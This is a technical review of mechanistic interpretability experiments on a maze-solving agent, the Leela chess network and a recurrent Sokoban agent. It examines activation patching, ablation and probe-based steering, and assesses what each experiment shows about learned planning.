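A sweep would show how high the activation must be before channel 55 affects the agent's behaviour. Experimenters would set the target cell to 0.6, 1, 2 and so on past 5.5, and measure the probability that the agent turns towards the target at a fork. Mini and colleagues tried a range of strengths when they tuned the edit and used a high value because it was more effective, but they published scores only for the strengths they chose.

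If the probability already rises at 0.6 and keeps rising smoothly, a usual value in channel 55 affects the mouse, and larger values mainly amplify that effect. If the probability doesn't rise until the value reaches 3, the result is ambiguous, because the edit might have activated a unit that natural values never activate, or the channel might need a value of 3 to make up for the other ten channels.

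Repeating the sweep with natural cheese values in the other ten channels would help resolve this. The experimenters could copy those values from a run with cheese at the target, then vary channel 55 from −0.2 upwards. If the turn requires a total rise of 8.5 in the additive model, channel 55 would have to reach 8.3 with the other ten channels at their no-cheese values, but only 0.3 with them at their natural cheese values, which contribute 8.0. If the threshold fell into the natural range, that would show that channel 55 can affect the decision in normal play. If it stayed at 3 in both sweeps, the edit would probably work through a mechanism that normal values don't activate.

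The second sweep could also show no effect at any natural value because the other ten channels are already enough to attract the mouse. Channel 55 would then be redundant in that maze, but it might still matter in mazes where the cheese only just attracts the mouse. The sweep should therefore include mazes where the unedited agent is about equally likely to go to the cheese or the corner.

### A motivation or a belief about the cheese

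Resampling couldn't determine whether channel 55 is part of a motivation, as Turner and colleagues call it, or a belief about where the cheese is, as a commenter suggested. If it is a belief, the +5.5 edit misleads the agent about the cheese's location without changing its goal.

The team defines motivation broadly enough that a map of the cheese's position counts as part of a motivation. They add that any motivation must ultimately be made up of simpler operations that don't look like motivations on their own.

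In a second, more specific reply, the team proposes that several channels encode the cheese's position, but each starts a computation that encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. If the channels were interchangeable records of one belief, editing any of them should have roughly the same effect. The more localized effect of channel 42 is only weak evidence for the team's proposal, because later layers could also combine several unequal records of the same belief.

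The commenter accepts that motivations must reduce to simpler operations, but thinks the distinction matters for control. Changing where this mouse registers cheese changes where it goes, because it uses that information only to go there. In a more capable agent with complicated plans, the same change of belief could lead to many different actions. For example, to make such an agent reliably put red balls in a blue basket, an experimenter would need to change what it values. Turner agrees that editing beliefs wouldn't give this kind of control. He says he is mainly interested in how learned motivations are structured, and doesn't expect this sort of redirection to be practical for very advanced systems.

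Both sides think channel 55 carries the cheese's position, so their disagreement about the channel itself is mostly over what to call that signal. "Belief" is the more cautious word, because the experiments change the location the signal encodes and don't show that the agent would want anything different there.

The network's value estimate might provide evidence beyond the mouse's movements. Like the CoinRun agent, the maze agent has a separate output that predicts future reward, which should generally be higher when the mouse is near cheese. The experimenters could put the mouse beside an empty target, set the channel 55 cell to +5.5, and see whether the estimate rises as it does beside real cheese. If it does, the edit affects the network's predictions as well as the mouse's actions, which fits a belief better than a motivation. If only the actions change, the case for a belief is weaker.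 The test would be more convincing with the eleven channels at natural values, since +5.5 could distort the value estimate as easily as the actions.

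## Choosing the altered position when patching a chess network

When Mini and colleagues resampled the cheese channels, their source mazes differed from the target maze in their walls as well as their cheese, so the effect of the cheese was hard to isolate. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by searching for a source position that differs from the original in one small but decisive detail. They were testing whether a chess network takes its own later moves into account when it chooses the next one.

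### A network trained to imitate search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores many continuations of a position and visits the promising ones most often. Jenner and colleagues studied only the network, which takes one position and outputs a probability for each legal move. A bot that used a slightly smaller Leela network without search reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

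Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how Leela's policy learns to match the search. If the search visits move $a$ from position $o$ a total of $N(a)$ times, training minimises

$$-\sum_a \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)} \ln \pi(a \mid o)$$

If the search visits one move 80 times and another 20 times, the network does best by giving them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Jenner and colleagues used a version trained on searches by an earlier Leela network, so its own training was supervised learning on data from a system that had learned by playing against itself.

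The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It represents each of the 64 squares as a vector of 768 numbers, which every layer updates. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information one square takes from the other. The logit of a move depends only on the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Patching works as it does in a convolutional network, except that the experimenter copies one square's vector instead of a channel.

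Leela normally receives earlier positions from the game as well as the current one. An altered board would need an invented history, which sometimes changed the output a lot for unclear reasons. Jenner and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network to play without a history. It stayed equally strong, but they have only anecdotal evidence that it still works the same way internally.

### Selecting puzzles and altering the board

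The experiments use puzzles from Lichess, in which only one move wins and the best continuation is known. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

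Filtering reduced an initial set of 900,000 puzzles to about 22,500. Leela had to give every correct move by the player a probability of at least 50%. A much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, had to give each of those moves at most 10%, which removed puzzles that simple rules of thumb can solve. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the continuation was close to forced.

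For each puzzle, they then chose an altered board in five steps:

1. Generate a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece to an empty square, and discard illegal positions.
2. Keep the candidates for which Leela's probability of the original best move falls below 10%.
3. Discard those that lower the weak network's log odds for that move by more than 0.2.
4. Discard those that make the position clearly better for the player, because they often do so by making some other move extremely good, such as capturing a queen.
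5. From the rest, take the board that changes the weak network's move probabilities least.

The log odds of a move with probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Going from at least 50% to below 10% lowers Leela's log odds by at least 2.2, while a fall of 0.2 in the weak network's log odds lowers a 5% probability to only 4.1%. The chosen alteration therefore ruins the best move for a reason that greatly lowers the move's probability in Leela but hardly changes it in the weak network. An enemy pawn that attacks the landing square would usually fail this test, because even the weak network responds to it.

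A random position from another game would be a poor source because most pieces would be on different squares, so nearly every vector in the network would change. Copying any of them could lower the probability of the best move for reasons unrelated to later moves.

Using the weak network makes look-ahead a more likely explanation for what remains, but it doesn't rule out heuristics. A network with 280 times as many parameters could have learned subtler patterns that the small one lacks the capacity to learn. For example, the larger network could recognise a typical mating pattern without working through the moves that lead to it.

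### Effects by square and layer

Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on the original board, replaced one square's vector at one layer with the corresponding vector from the altered board, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. They repeated this for every square and layer.

In the example, the position is altered on h6, where a piece would presumably block the rook's check along the h-file. In the early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect, as expected, since the inputs differ only on that square. In the middle layers, patching h4 has the largest effect, where the rook would land on the third move. In the late layers, the largest effect comes from patching g6, where the knight lands on the first move. The averages over all the puzzles follow the same pattern.

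At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average (± 0.04, two standard errors), equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares except the altered one and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These maxima average 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because the third-move square is fixed in advance, while the other figure uses the largest effect among about 61 squares in each puzzle.

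Copying all 64 vectors at once would reproduce the run on the altered board exactly, so the selection rule guarantees a total effect of at least 2.2. The third-move square alone therefore accounts for at most about 86% of the total on average, though even half would be a large share for one square out of 64.

The comparison squares may still differ from the third move's landing square in their position relative to the alteration. An alteration that spoils the third move will often be on a line through the landing square, as h6 and h4 are on the same file. The landing square's vector might change more than most simply because of where the altered piece stands. A closer control would use squares that have the same geometric relation to the alteration but play no part in the solution.

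### Zeroing a link between squares

If Leela uses information about the third move, some part of the network has to carry it to the squares that determine the first move. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time, again with values from the altered board. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect on the move. They also tested how the heads affect Leela's estimate of its chance of winning. They report a figure of 0.49 in log odds for L12H12 and describe the head as just as important for this estimate as for the move.

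This head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight passes information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. Jenner and colleagues tested whether that link matters by setting this one weight to zero. In over 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, a drop that would take a move's probability from 50% to below 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

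Zeroing the attention weight suits this experiment because the hypothesis is about a link between two squares. The weight determines how much information passes between them, while the vector at the attended square supplies the content. If L12H12 linked the squares equally strongly on the altered board, patching in the weight from that board would change nothing, even if the link were essential. Setting the weight to zero removes the link regardless of the altered board.

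Zero is also a fairly ordinary value for a single attention weight, because each square's weights over the 64 squares add up to 1, so most of them have to be small. However, if the experimenters remove a link with a weight of 0.7 without rescaling the others, the remaining weights add up to 0.3, which never happens naturally. But zeroing the other 4,095 weights distorts these sums for all 64 squares and still does less harm, so the distortion alone is unlikely to explain the result.

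A second zeroing experiment used heads whose attention follows the legal moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks by inspecting their attention patterns. If the third move was a rook move, they zeroed the weights through which the rook heads pass information out of the rook's landing square. They left the link to its starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. They used only puzzles with more than three moves, so that there were still moves to work out after the third.

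The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of those puzzles. Zeroing the same square's weights in heads for other pieces had little effect, as did choosing a random square. The test with other pieces is the better control because a random square is often irrelevant to the position. Its result makes it unlikely that just any damage around the third-move square would have had the same effect.

### What a small alteration can hide

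The replacement vectors all come from legal positions, but the patched network can still be in an unnatural state. In the example, the vector for h4 may reflect a blocked file while the other 63 reflect an open one, and this contradiction could lower the log odds. The two boards differ in only one detail, so there is much less to contradict than with a random board, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the 1.88 drop comes from the contradiction.

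A vector copied from the altered board can also raise the probability of a different move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, noticed that squares outside the solution suddenly become more important in the last layer. This usually happens because the patch includes the landing square of Leela's top move on the altered board. Copying that square's vector raises the move's logit and so lowers the correct move's probability, even if the information about the correct move is intact. This is probably a minor problem at layer 10, because the comparison with other squares normally includes that landing square and still averages only 0.55.

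Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect for the opponent's reply and were unsure why. They suggest that the reply is typically obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. The same reply may also be best on both boards, in which case the patch replaces the information with an identical copy. Cruz identified the opponent's moves with high accuracy using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read future moves from the network's vectors. The weak patching effect is therefore not good evidence that the network ignores the reply.

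The selection of puzzles also limits the conclusion. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the first and second moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. In the other 17% of the selected puzzles, nearly all the effects are weaker, and zeroing the main link in L12H12 has less effect than zeroing the rest of the head. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and their results don't measure how often it does so in an ordinary game.

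### Later studies of the same network

Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by 0.73 on average when the first two moves shared a square and the third went elsewhere. It had little effect when all three moves landed on different squares, or when the second and third shared one. L12H12 therefore does matter, but in a much narrower set of puzzles than one would infer from the average over all of them.

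The method also worked for longer continuations. The landing square of the fifth move affected the choice of the first in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied a lot. The effect for the seventh move was small. Cruz also studied positions where Leela did not clearly favor either of two first moves, and required an altered board that met the selection rules for both continuations. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles satisfied all the conditions. Patching the third-move square of one continuation often made the first move of the other more likely, as one would expect if the network compares them. But Cruz says the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

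Sandmann and colleagues repeated the main experiments on 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves and found the same pattern. They then tested 8,648 puzzles that the original selection had excluded because Leela's final choice is wrong. In these "forgotten" puzzles, the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The third-move square and the link in L12H12 also matter in these puzzles, though their effects are somewhat smaller. Look-ahead can therefore influence the network's probabilities without determining its move, which solved puzzles alone could not show.

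One forgotten puzzle also shows the limits of log odds as a measure. Zeroing the link lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, a reduction of 1.79 in log odds. That is nearly as large as the average reduction for the third-move square, but Leela would not have played the correct move either way.

To find the top-ranked move at an intermediate layer, Sandmann and colleagues set the contributions of all later layers to zero, which is itself a large ablation. The truncated networks play coherent chess and get stronger as more layers are kept, so their choices aren't arbitrary. But when a truncated network ranks a move first, the full network didn't necessarily select that move at that layer and then override it later.

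Sandmann and colleagues argue that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution in the last layers. The search gives the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average in these puzzles, so the training target isn't the cause. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and random vectors helped much less. However, on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Part of the gain may therefore come from a general preference for aggressive moves, which puzzles tend to reward, rather than from recovering solutions the network had already found.

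## Deleting memory in a recurrent Sokoban agent

The chess network receives the whole position before each move and keeps nothing from the previous one. A recurrent network can carry a plan in its hidden state, and experimenters can test for a plan by deleting part of that state between moves. But the agent will fail if it loses its plan or if the network can't process the altered state, so the values used to replace the deleted ones matter as much as in the maze.

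Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues tried two kinds of deletion on a Sokoban agent in *Interpreting learned search* (2025), which also appeared at a conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026). The agent solved no levels when they replaced its hidden state with averages, but it still solved many when they replaced more than half of the hidden state's channels with values freshly computed from the board.

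### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels here have four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid with walls around the edge. The agent has 120 moves and loses 0.1 points for each one. It gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and gains 10 for solving the level.

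Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed the network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* to see whether ordinary reinforcement learning could produce planning without built-in search. When they held the trained agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, it solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. The board doesn't change during those steps, so the hidden state must be accumulating something useful.

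The ablations use a network of the same design with 1.29 million parameters. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained it on 900,000 levels. It solves 99.3% of levels like those in training and 76.6% of medium levels, which Guez and colleagues had selected by removing levels that a trained agent could solve. The solve rates after ablation are for medium levels.

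The design's name is DRC(3,3), for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It has three convolutional recurrent layers and runs the whole stack three times per move. Each of these runs is a tick. A layer has 32 channels with one position for each square of the grid, and it stores two values at every position, a cell state $c$ and a hidden state $h$. At tick $n$, it updates them as follows:

$$c^n = f \odot c^{n-1} + i \odot j$$

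$$h^n = o \odot \tanh(c^n)$$

The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old cell state to keep, $i$ is the new content, $j$ sets how much of that content to write, and $o$ controls what the layer passes on. Taufeeque and colleagues call all four "gates". The network computes them from the observation, the layer's own previous $h$, and the $h$ of the layer below. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it uses the top layer's $h$ from the previous tick. $f$ and $j$ lie between 0 and 1, but $i$ and $o$ can be negative.

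Information from the previous move can therefore reach the next one by two routes. The old $c$, scaled by $f$, is a term in the sum, and the old $h$ affects the gate values.

### Averaging the states and gates

Taufeeque and colleagues replaced $c$ with its mean at the first tick of every move, in all three layers. At that tick, $c$ holds information from the previous move, so the edit blocks one route for memory but leaves $c$ unchanged during the other two ticks. The solve rate fell by 21.28%. Averaging the forget gate in the same way lowered it by 2.66%. Averaging $h$, $i$, $j$ or $o$ lowered it by 100%, so the agent solved no levels.

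These figures must be shares of the original solve rate, because a network that starts at 76.6% can't lose 100 percentage points. Averaging $c$ would leave a solve rate of about 60%, and averaging $f$ about 75%. The published margin for the cell state, ±0.04%, is too narrow to include chance variation between levels, which would be around half a percent even over all 50,000 medium validation levels. The drop is far larger than both the published margin and this variation.

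Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the information in $c$ isn't relevant for solving most levels and that memory passes mainly through $h$. The small effect of the forget gate fits this, since $f$ only scales the old $c$. But they also note that $c$ looks very similar to $h$. If both carry the same plan, $h$ can compensate when $c$ is averaged, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's OR gate. It is safer to conclude that the network can usually do without the old $c$ as long as $h$ is intact.

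The forget gate matters in four channels that accumulate the agent's next action, even though replacing it with its average everywhere reduced performance by only 2.66%.

The 100% losses are harder to interpret. Averaging $h$ would hurt performance if $h$ held the plan, but $h$ also carries the positions of boxes and targets from layer to layer. Averaging it over many levels blurs those positions, as if every square had a faint target.

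Replacing a gate with its mean can be just as disruptive, because the gates multiply other values. Suppose that on a square with a planned push, $c$ is −0.8 and $o$ is −0.9, which makes $h$ about +0.6, a strong signal. If the mean of $o$ is +0.1 because most squares have small positive values, the edit changes $h$ to about −0.07, which nearly removes the signal and reverses its sign. Taufeeque and colleagues found that at least one channel gets its positive values by multiplying two negative ones.

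A loss of 100% could therefore mean either that the component holds the plan or that the network can't process the state it was given. Losing memory wouldn't necessarily make an agent fail every level, since a ResNet, a convolutional network without memory, solves 59.4% of medium levels when trained on the same game. But the DRC learned to rely on its memory, and without any it might walk in circles until time runs out. To separate the effect of losing memory from the effect of an unusable state, the experimenters needed a replacement that the network could process.

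### Channels that mark a path

The network has 96 hidden-state channels, 32 in each layer. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them and sorted them by what each seemed to represent.

| Channels | Number | What they mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box movement | 20 | squares from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
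| Combined path | 29 | planned moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | the agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | unclear |

They call the 59 channels in the top three rows path channels. A high value at a square in a box-down channel means the agent will push a box down when it is on that square. A plan to push a box two squares down and then one to the right would appear as two neighbouring high values in a box-down channel and one in a box-right channel at the square where the path turns.

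The network uses separate short-term and long-term channels to handle two boxes that have to cross the same square in different directions, which would cause trouble with a single map per direction. Short-term channels predict box moves over roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term ones predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, the later move stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, and then appears in a short-term one.

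The labels fit some channels better than others. A regression predicted each channel's activations from the visible board and the agent's actual future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 66% for box channels but only 48% for combined path channels, which make up half of the 59. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, partly because the channels can also represent plans that the network later rejects. They trained four more networks from other random seeds and found similar numbers of box and agent channels, but the deletion results come from one network.

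### Recomputing a channel from the board

The gentler method replaces a channel's accumulated values with ones that the network computes from a single observation. Before the agent chooses its move at time $t$, the experimenters:

1. set the network's whole state to zero in a separate run;
2. run the network for one move on the previous observation, $o_{t-1}$;
3. copy the chosen channels from this run into the real state, leaving the other channels alone;
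4. run the network on the current observation, $o_t$, as usual.

If $g$ is the network's update over one full move and $K$ is the set of chosen channels, the edited state is

$$\tilde s_{t-1}^{\,k} = \begin{cases} g(0, o_{t-1})^k & \text{if } k \in K \\ s_{t-1}^{\,k} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Only the separate run starts from zeros, so the real network never runs with zeroed channels. A recurrent network normally starts an episode from a zero state, so the copied values are the ones it would have after its first move in a level that began from that board. If the experimenters replaced every channel, the whole state would match the state after that first move.

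Recomputing preserves whatever the network can compute from one image in three ticks, such as the positions of the boxes and the beginnings of a plan, and removes anything that took longer. Most of the network's connections pass information only to neighbouring squares, so the network needs several moves to plan a long path, and the edited agent has to start again each time.

The table gives the published drops in solve rate. The last column applies them to the original rate of 76.6%.

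| Channels recomputed | Path channels left intact | Drop in solve rate | Implied solve rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 59 path channels | 0 | 57.6% | 32% |
| 37 random path channels | 22 | 41.3% | 45% |
| All 37 other channels | 59 | 10.5% | 69% |

Recomputing a random subset of 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as recomputing the 37 non-path channels, so the number of channels can't explain the difference. The comparison uses only one such subset, but the choice of subset is unlikely to account for a gap of 31 percentage points.

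These results are good evidence that the path channels hold most of the memory the agent needs. Taufeeque and colleagues make the slightly stronger claim that the computations essential for long-term planning happen primarily in these channels. Recomputing doesn't test that claim, because the other channels keep working throughout and could help compute the plan at every tick without storing anything from one move to the next.

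One of the entity channels marks boxes and targets. According to the team's informal notes, ablating it "changed" 18 of 20 levels, which could refer to the outcome or the moves. Yet recomputing all 37 non-path channels, including this one, lowered the solve rate by only 10.5%. The boxes and targets are visible in every observation, so recomputing the channel restores the information the agent needs without relying on memory.

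The agent still solves an implied 32% of levels after the path channels lose their memory, so it can solve many levels with plans that are only a move or two old. This makes it less likely that the earlier 100% loss from averaging $h$ happened just because averaging deletes a plan. The comparison isn't exact, because averaging $h$ affects all 96 channels, and recomputing all 96 would be a closer match. If the agent still solved a fair number of levels after that, the 100% loss would have to come mainly from the averages themselves.

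### What recomputing still disturbs

When the experimenters recompute only some channels, they combine parts of the state of different ages. After 20 moves, the path channels might contain the start of a new plan while the others still reflect the old one. Recomputing 37 random path channels creates a worse mixture, because the 22 old ones may represent pushing a box left while the recomputed ones represent pushing it up. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) suspected a similar problem when they edited a single square to change the agent's action, since the rest of the state still contained contradictory information.

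Recomputing the non-path channels also mixes old and new values, but it only partly controls for this problem. Many of those channels describe the current board, so their new values should be close to the old ones and cause less inconsistency.

The edit may also reset the agent's record of elapsed time. Two of the combined path channels seem to track how much of the episode has passed, one by increasing steadily at the outer walls, and recomputing returns them to their values at the start of a level. The agent often walks back and forth before its first push, which gives the network more time to improve its plan, so an agent whose state always resembles the first move might keep pacing until the 120 moves run out. Counting how many failures end with a stuck box and how many end with an unfinished but solvable level would show whether this happens.

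To separate lost planning time from these side effects, the experimenters could run the network ten times on the previous observation, instead of once, before copying the path channels. The copied channels would still come from a separate run, but they would contain a more complete plan. If the solve rate recovered, most of the 57.6% drop would come from losing the plan. If it didn't, mismatched channels or the reset clock would be more likely explanations.

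It is also unclear whether the experimenters replaced $c$ along with $h$. If they replaced only $h$, the cell state could restore part of the old plan, and the 57.6% would be an underestimate.

### Cutting the connections between directions

The recompute method shows where the network stores its plan but not how it chooses between plans. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that short-term channels for different directions have mostly negative connections to each other. A strong "down" signal on a square lowers the "right" signal there, and vice versa, until one direction remains.

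A simplified model shows how a small lead can settle the choice. Suppose two directions start at 1.0 and 0.9, and every tick, each becomes 1.2 times its own value minus 0.4 times the other's. Their difference grows by a factor of 1.6 per tick, while their sum shrinks by a factor of 0.8. After four ticks they are at about 0.72 and 0.06. Setting the negative connection to zero keeps their ratio at 10 to 9, so neither direction suppresses the other.

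To test this in the real network, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good paths, where the agent could push the box down then right, or right then down. In the unedited network, both paths started with similar activations, and the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within a couple of moves. When they zeroed the weights connecting the box-down and box-right channels, both paths stayed active.

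Zero is a sensible value here, as it was for the attention link in the chess network, because it removes a connection rather than an activation. The resulting state isn't very strange at first either, because the unedited network also represents both paths briefly, but it becomes unusual when both persist.

Connections between channels for different directions also let a plan turn a corner, so zeroing all the weights between "down" and "right" presumably removes those connections as well as the competition. But losing the ability to turn should make paths shorter or incomplete, so it doesn't explain why a path that would normally disappear survived.

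This is a clear demonstration in one level, but the published result shows the network's activations without measuring how the agent plays. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides from their conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe the edited network as unable to select a plan. But an agent can still choose an action when two plans are active, and the edit might barely change its moves when both paths are equally good. Repeating the edit over many levels, with and without two good paths, would show how much the agent depends on competition between plans.

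### Forcing positive values at walls

Sometimes a plan runs into a wall and the network has to abandon it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that path channels take negative values at obstacles. The connections that normally extend a plan from one square to the next then carry the negative value back along the path, erasing the plan square by square and leaving room for another. They compare this to backtracking in a search algorithm.

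Their appendix on backtracking tests this in cases where a planned square lost more than half of its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square had become negative. The experimenters replaced the negative value with its absolute value and counted this as a success if the planned square no longer lost activation. The intervention succeeded in 85.1% (± 5.0 points) of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% (± 3.3) for short-term ones. If the cases are independent, these margins correspond to about 195 and 880 cases.

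The forced value has a natural size but the wrong sign for that location. It signals to later computations that the path continues through the wall, so it both removes the negative signal and adds support for the plan. Suppose a planned square would stay at 1.0 by itself, but the wall lowers it by 0.4 and something else lowers it by 0.35.

| Value at the wall | Effect of the wall | Resulting activation | Counts as a success? |
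| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative, as normal | −0.40 | 0.25 | – |
| Zero | 0 | 0.65 | no |
| Forced positive | +0.40 | 1.05 | yes |

In this example, the planned square would lose activation even without the negative signal, but forcing the value to be positive hides that other cause. The 85.1% may therefore overstate how often the negative value is the only reason the network abandons part of a plan. Setting the value to zero would test this better.

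Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower success rate in short-term channels to negative values that serve other functions. Some come from the competition between directions, and others seem to help the agent avoid pushes that would make the level unsolvable. They expect excluding those cases to raise the rate, which is plausible but untested.

Both success rates measure changes in activations over a single step, so they don't measure how often backtracking changes the agent's route. The slides give one example in which backtracking did change the route. The network had planned a path through a wall, and when the experimenters ablated the negative activations, the network no longer backtracked and the agent ignored the wall.

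## Writing a different plan into the Sokoban agent

The deletions showed that the Sokoban agent relies on the plan in its path channels. Writing a different plan into the network tests whether the agent will follow a route the experimenters chose.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using a DRC(3,3) network they had trained for 250 million steps on 8-by-8 boards. The network solves 97.3% of unseen levels like those in training.

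### Reading the plan with a linear probe

To write a plan, experimenters first have to know how the network encodes one. Probes, small classifiers like those Cruz trained on the chess network, can help. A linear probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$ and computes a logit

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the vector of activations at one square. The answer with the highest logit is the probe's prediction.

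Bush and colleagues trained probes on the cell state after the last tick of each move. For each square, one type predicts the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and the other the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. With 32 channels and five answers, a probe has only 160 weights, too few to work out a plan from the board by itself. In the second layer, the box probe had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 for the four directions. F1 penalises both missed and false detections, and its maximum is 1. The same kind of probe applied directly to the board scored 0 for three of the directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

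Accurate prediction doesn't show that the network uses the probe's direction.

### Adding the probe's weights to the cell state

Bush and colleagues tested this by adding a probe's weights to the cell state at a square:

$$g' = g + \alpha w_k$$

This is a steering vector for a single square, taken from a classifier instead of a difference between two runs. Adding it raises the logit for answer $k$ by $\alpha \lVert w_k \rVert^2$. Adding the box probe's "right" weights should add a push to the right to the plan, and adding its "never" weights should remove a planned push.

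They built two sets of 200 levels, each with 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. The unedited agent takes the short option. To make it take the long one, the experimenters combined two edits, both with $\alpha = 1$:

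1. At every time step, they added the "never" weights on the squares of the short route.
2. They added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, and stopped once the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it.

The pseudocode repeats the additions once per time step but doesn't specify the tick. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control edits used random vectors of similar length. The table gives averages over five trained and five random probes, with standard deviations for the random probes.

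| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The trained probes probably didn't succeed by causing general damage, because the agent still had to solve the level. But for the agent's route, the success rates with random vectors vary widely. Five rates with a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points must include at least one of about 70% or higher, so some random vectors redirected the agent in most levels.

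This is likely because unusual activations along the short path can deter the agent from taking it, so only the long path remains. Omitting the "never" edits also reduced success much more for the agent's route than for the box's. The agent result is therefore better evidence that the edits can block a path than that they can write a new one. The box result in layer 3 is more convincing evidence that they can write one, since random vectors rarely worked there.

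The edit succeeds most often in layer 3, although the box probe predicts best in layer 2. The probe's average F1 for the four directions is about 0.92 in layer 2 and 0.84 in layer 3.

The strength $\alpha = 1$ has no special meaning, because the length of $w_k$ depends on how the classifier was trained and needn't match the natural range of the activations. When Bush and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the success rate fell at low and high values. Editing more squares of the long route raised the success rate at low strengths and lowered it at high ones. This pattern is consistent with their explanation that high strengths cause failures by producing off-distribution activations.

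They also tried to improve the agent's play. In 200 "Cutoff" levels, immediately pushing the nearest box onto its target blocks a corridor to another box. The unedited agent normally solves none of these levels, but it solves most of them if it has to stand still for a few steps first. Adding direction vectors at every tick until the agent moved the nearest box let it solve some of the levels without waiting.

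Any disturbance that delays the first push could help by giving the network more time, so a random-vector control is essential. In layer 2, a vector for the agent stepping into the corridor worked well, while a vector for pushing the box out of the way did no better than a random one. In layer 3, the box vector worked much better than the agent vector.

### Setting the probe's output on difficult levels

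Hand-built levels with two clear routes are favourable places to redirect an agent. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested their network on about 24,000 cases from Sokoban's hard levels, with a different edit. For a probe with weights $p$ and activations $h$, they made the smallest change that raises the logit to a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

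They also set the logits for the other answers to zero. The size of the change depends on the current state and the length of $p$. For example, if $p \cdot h = 5$ and $\alpha = 30$, the edit moves the activations by 5 when $p$ has length 5 and by 12.5 when $p$ has length 2.

They searched for the most effective strengths and used 30 for boxes and 10 for the agent, so the scores are roughly the best this edit can achieve. Under the usual softmax, a logit of 10 against four zeros already gives a probability of 99.98%, so 30 is far more than is needed for a near-certain probe output. Taufeeque and colleagues report that high strengths can cause random actions.

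The edit changed the box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases, but the agent's direction in only 7.1%. Box edits seemed to fail when the new push would leave the box stuck, so the researchers added a "best-case" score, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without an obvious deadlock. The best-case scores were 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

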